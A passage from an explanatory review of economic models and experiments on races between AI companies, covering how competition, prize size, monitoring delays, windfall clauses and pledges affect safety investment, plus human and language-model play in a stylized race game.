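| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it once the labs count all the harm they cause closes only 39% of the original gap. The 65% figure is the average of the two. The order matters so much because the causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

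The results also depend on the size of the danger. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing lab will accept a month's delay even if it removes only 1.7% of the hazard. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap in risk if removed first and 20% if removed second.

Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the effect of one firm slowing down alone. In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. If the prize were smaller, rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

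Requiring more safety work helps less than it might, because labs respond by racing harder. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set the labs' speed.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed supply among the labs.

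If every lab in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would advance everyone. This result contrasts with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a leader a reason to hurry, while sharing research removes the lead. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can use whatever the labs publish.

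### When one company builds on another's model

In these races, safety slows a company down. It can also save a company money, as in Tsoy's model of a provider that supplies a language model to competing businesses. For example, the businesses might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but this does not directly harm the provider.

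The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies decide how much safety training to add, and then they compete for customers.

Each agency aims for a certain total level of safety and pays for whatever the provider has not supplied. If its target is 100 units and the provider supplies 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider supplies 70, the agency adds only 30, and its chatbot is no safer than before. Total safety rises only once the provider supplies more than the agencies' target, at which point they add nothing. The provider is more likely to do this when there are many agencies, because its work benefits all of them.

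The agencies usually spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when it decides how much to spend. However, stronger competition can reduce profits so much that total spending on safety falls.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose an extra $1 million of safety work would save the agencies $1.5 million in total, and the provider can capture half of that in higher fees. It would recover only $750,000, so it would not do the work. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the remaining $250,000, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided what to spend. Tsoy identifies this as a collective action problem and suggests that subsidizing the provider could help solve it.

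In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the agencies would not reduce total spending on safety, and a strict enough one would raise it. If the standard were too strict, the agencies might stop using the provider's AI model or the provider might leave the market. Tsoy also finds that the provider spends more on safety when it charges a subscription than when it charges per use.

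### A promise to share extreme profits

Companies racing to win a prize might race less hard if they agreed in advance to share it. A windfall clause is a binding promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI, such as profits above 1% of the world's economic output. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

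The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Winners and losers value these donations equally, but less than they would value winning the money themselves. The new term is donation enmity, *w*, which measures how bad a company considers the donations on a scale from 0 (as good as its own success) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause makes the prize worth only 1 − τ*w* to the winner, but it also makes losing less painful. Enmity between the companies falls from *e* to

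*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*w*)

In the earlier example, the lead was 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, so the leader's safety was 0.4. If the companies promise half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, enmity falls to about 0.31, the leader's safety rises to 0.64, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. The prize is now worth only 0.8 to the leader, but the leader is more likely to receive it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.35. If the companies promised about 71% of the prize, the leader would choose full safety and its expected payoff would be 0.71.

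Companies can also sign before they know who is ahead. In that case, only a promise of the whole prize guarantees full safety, because the race might turn out to be very close. With two companies, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both would still sign if donation enmity were no higher than about 0.4. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more by avoiding disaster. At an enmity of 1, for example, they would accept a donation enmity of up to about 0.7.

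The payoffs in Bova and colleagues' model give reason to doubt their conclusion that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they knew their positions. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity would be fully safe without the clause, so giving away its profits would gain it nothing. In the two-company case with an enmity of 0.5, the lead is this large about 56% of the time. If such a leader had promised the whole prize and donation enmity were 0.4, the clause would cut its payoff from 1 to 0.6.

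The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks giving away its profits while a rival keeps its own, but a single refusal blocks the agreement. A winner might also become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that should enforce its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that companies would look for credible ways to commit because they have so much to gain from the clause.

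The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers, giving them more wealth and power than they would have under normal corporate governance. Managers might race harder if winning let them decide where a vast sum went. The formal model excludes this incentive by assuming that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. The real clause would come closer to that assumption if an independent body chose the recipients.

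### Directions, sizes and reactions

These models are most useful for working out which way a change would push companies, and under what assumptions. In the race models, a bigger advantage from winning reduces safety. More competitors usually reduce it too, although Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. In Tsoy's model, competition increases spending on safety because unsafe products are costly to the businesses that use them. Anyone applying these results to a real risk therefore has to ask who would bear the losses from an accident.

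The models are much less reliable for estimating the size of the effects. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, or how much capability a company gives up by taking full precautions. Gan's figures vary widely with the assumed strength of the contest. Halving that strength lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%. If racing carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed pace of research.

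Models with a single choice of safety also leave out how companies respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams that gradually cut their precautions as their rivals do the same, but calculate only where this process ends. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that a one-choice model cannot address whether companies can observe one another and coordinate over time. A company that could see its rival stop might stop too.

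## Models in which firms react to each other over time

Two companies that expect to keep competing can punish each other later for cutting corners on safety now. This threat can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as both care enough about the future.

Suppose the companies play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once a year. A company gets *a* = 3 if both are careful, *c* = 4 if it alone cuts corners, *d* = 1 if both do, and 0 if it alone is careful. Each company is careful until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a company values next year's payoff compared with the same payoff today. Staying careful is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting brings 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good when

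δ ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*) = (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

A company that values next year at least a third as much as this year will therefore cooperate if it expects its rival to use the same strategy, but it will still defect if it expects its rival to defect every year.

A race with a decisive finish weakens the threat of punishment. If both companies know which year is the last, neither can punish the other for defecting in it, so both will defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain finish avoids this problem but makes future payoffs count for less. If a company discounts next year's payoff by 5% and there is a 70% chance that the race will end before then, δ is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29, which is too low to sustain cooperation. A large prize also makes defecting more tempting. If a company could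 win 40 instead of 4 by being the only one to cut corners, δ would have to be at least 0.95.

### Choosing a speed at every moment

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms in a race with no finish line. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and immediately sees the other's choice. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1.

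There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the hazard may grow with the leader's distance from the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger until safety has caught up.

A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of capability it adds and falls by β for each unit its rival adds, where α is larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year. If both pace, moving along the threshold at speed *g*, it grows by only *g*(α − β) a year.

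Suppose the hazard is a constant λ a year anywhere above the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of *r* a year. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*). The hazard has the same effect as extra discounting, because it is a yearly chance of losing all later profits. For two firms that start on the threshold, the values are

joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

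joint racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. The discount rate cancels out. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, profits grow by 4% a year with racing and 2% with pacing, so the cutoff hazard is 2% a year. With a discount rate of 10% and a hazard of 3%, pacing is worth 12.5 times current annual profit and racing is worth about 11.1 times.

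A hazard of 2% a year adds up to an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. In this example, firms that care only about profit would accept any hazard below that, and would be in a Deadlock. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would start to prefer pacing at a lower hazard.

### When pacing is an equilibrium

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* mainly considers equilibria in which the firms' speeds depend only on their current capabilities and the safety threshold. There are two cutoffs. The examples in this table use α = 0.08 and β = 0.04, with *g* still at 0.5.

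| Hazard per year | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 2% | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 2% to 4% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 4% | Only pacing |

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, a firm that starts level with its rival can race and do at least as well as if both raced, whatever the rival does. So it will not accept joint pacing, which is worth less than joint racing.

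Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing soon loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader is on the threshold and slows to *g* for a short time, it avoids the hazard λ and gives up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. The rival's progress costs the leader the same either way. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, slowing down is therefore worthwhile, and racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium. This argument applies only to a leader, because if the firms were level, neither could reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

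At every hazard level where both firms prefer joint pacing, they can sustain it. A firm that speeds up gains almost no lead before its rival responds, so it cannot profit by cheating as it could in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The paper also shows that a grim trigger can sustain pacing under more general assumptions about profits. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the firms can pace forever if and only if both prefer that to racing.

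Firms may still race if they start too far above the threshold. In the example with a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 10%, two equally advanced firms would pause if they were less than about 1.3 units above it. At that distance, safety would take 2.6 years to catch up. If they were further above the threshold, they would keep racing, because the lost growth and exposure to disaster during the wait would be too great. Firms that would agree to pace today might therefore refuse later.

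In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may have to slow down to allow this. A leader far above the threshold would rather keep its lead and race forever.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example halve, from 2% and 4% to 1% and 2%. When the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply if λ is replaced by the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. In that case, greater patience also helps sustain pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazards later in a race.

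If the firms' choices can depend on everything that has happened, many more equilibria are possible. For all of them, the paper sets an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. A firm can count on some minimum payoff because it can always pause and its rival also wants to avoid disaster. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that it gives a firm less than this minimum. The limit applies to firms that start level on the threshold, if *r* is greater than α and *g* is greater than one half, but it does not guarantee that they will pace.

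### Hidden internal models

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how advanced their latest models are. In another version of the model, a new capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and danger, only after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever.

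Between the two cutoffs, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the figures used so far, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 8 months |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8.2 years |

The longest lag at which pacing can last is much shorter when firms gain mostly at each other's expense. If α were 0.44 and β were 0.40, the lower cutoff would still be 2%, but the longest lag at a 3% hazard would fall from 8.2 years to about 7 months. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and can last at any lag if it is above the upper one, though joint racing also remains an equilibrium there.

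Firms could therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access). When firms can respond to each other, knowing their rivals' progress lets them deter cheating. The same knowledge could increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where firms choose only once.

### Firms that copy success

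Firms in some of these models work out the best response to their rivals, while firms in evolutionary models copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulated 100 firms that compete in pairs. A firm is always safe, always unsafe, or conditional (it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move). From time to time, a firm compares its results with another's and is more likely to adopt the other's strategy if that firm has done better. Firms also occasionally try a strategy at random.

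In this type of model, safe development is slower and costs more. Firms earn some income in each round of the race. The first to finish wins a large prize, and firms that tie share it. A firm that develops unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose unsafe firms develop 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If two safe firms earn 1 each per unit of time, the payoffs are approximately:

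| The firm's strategy | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 3(1 − *p*) | 1.5(1 − *p*) |

Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 33%. But if half the firms are safe, a safe firm earns 0.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2.25(1 − *p*), so copying favours safety only if *p* is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though every firm would be better off if all were safe. If unsafe firms are *s* times as fast as safe ones, the two cutoffs are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

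The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is between 33% and 67%, and an assurance game when *p* is higher. When *p* is 78%, the trust threshold is one half.

Conditional firms, which base their behavior on what their rivals do, do not change these cutoffs. By the time they respond to an unsafe rival, that rival already has the advantage it needs to win the prize. The simulation is therefore an example of how retaliation becomes useless when a race has a decisive finish.

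If *p* is below 33%, unsafe development gives the firms a higher average payoff, so a rule that forces them to be safe makes them worse off. Han and colleagues call this a loss of social welfare, but they measure welfare by the firms' own payoffs. If disasters also hurt the public, the rule could be justified even if the risk were much lower.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and retaliation works. Suppose two firms share an income of 4 each round, and safety costs each safe firm 1. Two safe firms earn 1 each and two unsafe firms earn 2(1 − *p*) each, so both earn more if both are safe when *p* is above 50%. But conditional firms outcompete unsafe ones once *p* is above 25%. When *p* is between 25% and 50%, the firms end up safer than is best for their own profits, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks.

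The case for encouraging risk depends on who bears it. In the basic model, a conditional firm that turns unsafe in response to its rival runs no risk of disaster itself. In a variant where a disaster also wipes out the other firm's gains, the case disappears because conditional firms outcompete unsafe ones only if *p* is above 50%.

The length of the race also determines whether monitoring works. In the model, a firm caught acting unsafely loses a round's income. This penalty discourages unsafe conduct in a long race, but in a short one it is trivial compared with the prize.

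### Penalties, rewards and pledges

A safe firm could try to slow down an unsafe rival, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) assume that this also slows the punisher. If the penalty is severe enough to stop both firms, safety prevails in short races whenever it is better for them collectively. In the example above, the cutoff for safety to spread falls from 78% to 33%. But penalties can also discourage unsafe development when its risk is so low that all the firms would gain from it.

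Firms can instead reward safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff with them, which helps those rivals develop AI faster. Han and colleagues found that in several scenarios such rewards sped up development, kept it safe, and did not suppress low-risk innovation the way penalties can.

To punish unsafe conduct only when it is harmful, a regulator would need to know how dangerous each technology is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) argues that voluntary pledges are a way around this problem. In its model, firms choose whether to pledge to be safe, and only those that break the pledge face punishment. If the risk is low, firms that refuse to sign and develop quickly do best. If it is intermediate, the most successful firms sign the pledge, keep it when their rival also signs, and punish rivals that break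 it. They develop quickly when their rival refuses to sign.

The punishment has to hurt the cheating firm much more than the firm that imposes it. In the favourable case, it cuts the cheating firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7. When punishing stopped the punisher completely, some firms that signed and then cheated survived. An outside institution could punish cheating firms instead, with similar results, but someone would still have to detect the cheating.

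Differences in how firms are connected can matter too. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied which firms competed with and copied one another. Arranging the firms in a grid, with four neighbours each, barely changed the results. Unsafe conduct became much less common when a few firms had many connections and most had few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms.

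It is doubtful how much of this applies to frontier developers. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 firms, whereas the frontier has only a few companies, which all compete with one another. Frontier companies also have no large record of finished races, so they cannot simply copy the strategy that has won most often. These models may better describe habits that spread through the wider AI industry than a leading company's decision about its next AI model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* compares a related model with the choices of human players. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, lists the effects of users' trust and of public scandals among the open questions.

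### More firms, delayed news and unknown thresholds

More competitors make safety harder to sustain in the evolutionary model. With five firms in a short race, safety is still better for all of them if *p* is above 33%. But it spreads by copying only if *p* is above 94%, compared with 78% for two firms. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe firm, which then wins the prize.

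*Cooperating against Catastrophe* covers only two firms and assumes that they know where the safety threshold is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the second assumption. Two firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop for good, and a disaster occurs if the leader crosses an unknown danger point.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will still stop even without knowing where the danger point is. They do so no later than one of them would if its rival were not advancing. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice, until the last firm also prefers to stop. The firms do have to agree on how the hazard changes as technology advances.

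This result can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and it remains exposed to disaster because the rival is still advancing. If the average delay is too long, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race for ever. In one numerical example, with a discount rate of 10% a year and a very high hazard, this happens when the average delay is more than 15 years. If firms find out quickly, both eventually stop under fairly general conditions, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

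A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, racing for ever is the only equilibrium, even when both are willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping together is also an equilibrium. At high levels, two willing firms become increasingly unlikely to race for ever as trust rises.

Faster news does not always help when firms have these doubts. In the same numerical example, suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

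| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Willing firms may stop together or race for ever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Willing firms always race for ever |
| Less than about 7 months | Willing firms still cannot stop together, but one can stop first and the other follow |

When a firm learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof carries a serious risk of disaster, so the firm may prefer to stop at an agreed date. A shorter delay makes waiting less risky, and if both firms wait, neither stops. When the delay is shorter still, a firm can accept the risk of stopping first because a willing rival will soon follow. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shorter delay never makes pacing harder, but its firms can restart after a pause and are certain that their rival is rational.

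In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard makes firms stop sooner. This effect can also reverse if existing technology carries a permanent risk that continues after the firms stop. Their decision then depends on how much risk further development would add. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

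## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Experiments can test whether people respond to the payoffs of an AI race as the formal models assume.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

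Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups of players and kept the other rules the same.

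Players also earned points in every round:

| The player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player 1.4 points more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. If both players choose Unsafe, each earns 2 points instead of the 1 they would each earn if both chose Safe, so a single round is a Deadlock.

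The prize and the risk of a setback can turn the whole race into a different game. Suppose each player is either always safe or always unsafe, and let *m* be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, a player can expect:

| The player's strategy | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *m*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *m*) | (1 − *m*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *m*) |

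Two safe players are in equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *m*), or a maximum risk of at least 51.5%. Two unsafe players are in equilibrium if 68(1 − *m*) ≥ 5.4, or a maximum risk of no more than 92.1%. Raising the risk therefore takes the players through several games:

| Maximum risk | Equilibrium | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Deadlock |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
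| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both safe or both unsafe | Assurance game |
| Above 92.1% | Both safe | Safety pays whatever the rival does |

The versions with maximum risks of 60% and 90% are both assurance games, but they require very different amounts of trust. In the 60% version, being safe is the better choice only if the rival is at least 68% likely to be safe, while in the 90% version a 3% chance is enough.

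Real players can change their behaviour during the race, so they can exploit a rival who always plays safe. They can choose Unsafe only in the first round, then keep their half-step lead by playing safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this brings only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99. When Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels.

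At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other. This strategy does well against an unsafe rival partly because the player using it stays half a step behind, loses the race, and so never faces a setback. In a real AI race, coming second would not protect a company from a disaster that hit everyone.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions from the second round onward, made by 338 people in 172 pairs.

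| Maximum risk | Players | Trust needed to prefer "always safe" to "always unsafe" | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | No amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 3% | 56% |

The experimenters had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, but they found no difference. At 90%, a player who chose Unsafe 56% of the time and won had about an even chance of losing everything. An evolutionary model of the same game predicts that unsafe choices will almost disappear at this level of risk. The stag hunt experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues combined also gave reason to expect more caution, because people in them cooperated more when cooperating required less trust.

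The second registered prediction was about attitudes to risk. Each player first chose one of six coin-toss gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to a toss for either 2 or 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and people did play less safely in it. But they ran the three versions at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant.

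Neither prediction was confirmed, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to match their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would take a player from a 50% chance of choosing it to about 70%. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. When a player's own last move was Safe, the odds were about 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival in the main analysis. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

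The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step behind. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Unsafe players also move faster, so a player's position depends on earlier choices, and the data cannot isolate the effect of being behind.

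Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but their experiment cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. People developing alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often for the extra points. A version with no rival, or with a smaller prize, would test this.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with seven language models. Five of the seven are small, low-cost versions, although all are described as frontier models in the paper's title. Each model controlled both companies in 30 races, ten at each level of risk. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

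| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The "extreme policies" in the paper's title are narrow, sometimes almost fixed ways of playing, and are not necessarily dangerous. GPT-5-nano mostly played safe at every level of risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did at 90%. This is the best pattern for the two players together, because when both play unsafe they earn slightly more than when both play safe at 10%, but far less at 90% (7 points against 59). Gemini 3 Flash also responded to the risk but still chose Unsafe 54% of the time when the maximum risk was 90%.

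Pham and colleagues compared the variety of play by using a computer program to group games whose first five rounds were similar. It found eleven common patterns. People's games included all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, as about half its games fitted none of the patterns.

People would probably look more varied in any comparison like this one, because the human data come from 340 different people and each model's data come from one system playing repeatedly. One person who played 60 times might be just as predictable as a model.

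A model's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive had a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured by the coin-toss gambles, had almost no relation to how they played. The models' results are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do, and only limited evidence of what the same models would do with a different prompt.

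It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. A model may choose Safe because it has weighed the payoffs, or because the word "safe" sounds like the right answer.

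Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three to five companies:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither language model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, although many of the formal models would suggest such a decline. But these races are a poor test of that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. Companies shared 4 points of income each round regardless of how many there were, so two safe companies would each gain 1 point after paying for safety, while five would each lose 0.2.

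### When everyone suffers the disaster

In the races described so far, a reckless player risks only their own earnings. Experiments on shared disasters come mostly from climate change research. Milinski and colleagues introduced one of the best-known games in 2008, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes its rules. Six players each receive €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the rest of their money. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

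If the group reaches the target, each player who contributed a fair share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep €36 when the probability of disaster is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. The group therefore gains from cooperating only in the 90% version, and even in that version only about half the groups reached the target.

These players knew the target, the deadline and the probability of disaster, but they could not be sure that the others would do their part.

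Communication can help players cooperate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made the first three rounds' decisions, with three players giving the maximum and three giving nothing. This left those who gave nothing richer. When players could not communicate, the rich ones kept giving much less. When they could make non-binding pledges, groups were much more likely to avoid disaster, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, although it did not sway committed free riders.

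### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but AI companies do not know how capable a model can become before it is too dangerous to build, or how much safety work would be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Their participants, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, played in groups of ten.

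Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. They then decided once how many chips to contribute.

In some groups, the threshold was 150 chips, so a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students had contributed 135, a student who gave nothing would save the €6 but lose €15 in the disaster and €0.75 in payments from the missing chips. Contributing was clearly better for a student who expected the others to contribute their share.

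In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more chip reduced the probability of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. With the €0.05 payment, each student gained €0.20. Once a student had used up the cheap chips, another chip cost that student €1, while the group as a whole gained €2. Uncertainty had therefore turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them bought the expensive chips, but no student had a selfish reason to do so.

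| | Threshold of 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 chips | 166 chips |
| Average total pledged | 147 chips | 158 chips |
| Average total contributed | 151 chips | 77 chips |
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The students who did not know the threshold promised more than those who did, but gave about half as much. Of those who did not know it, 82% gave less than they had promised, compared with 2% of those who did. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold did so because one student in each gave far less than promised.

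Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have the same effect. In another version, the threshold was still 150, but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. All ten groups avoided the disaster. If this applies to AI, companies may be able to cooperate without agreeing on how bad a catastrophe would be, but they may have more trouble if they cannot tell which step would cause it.

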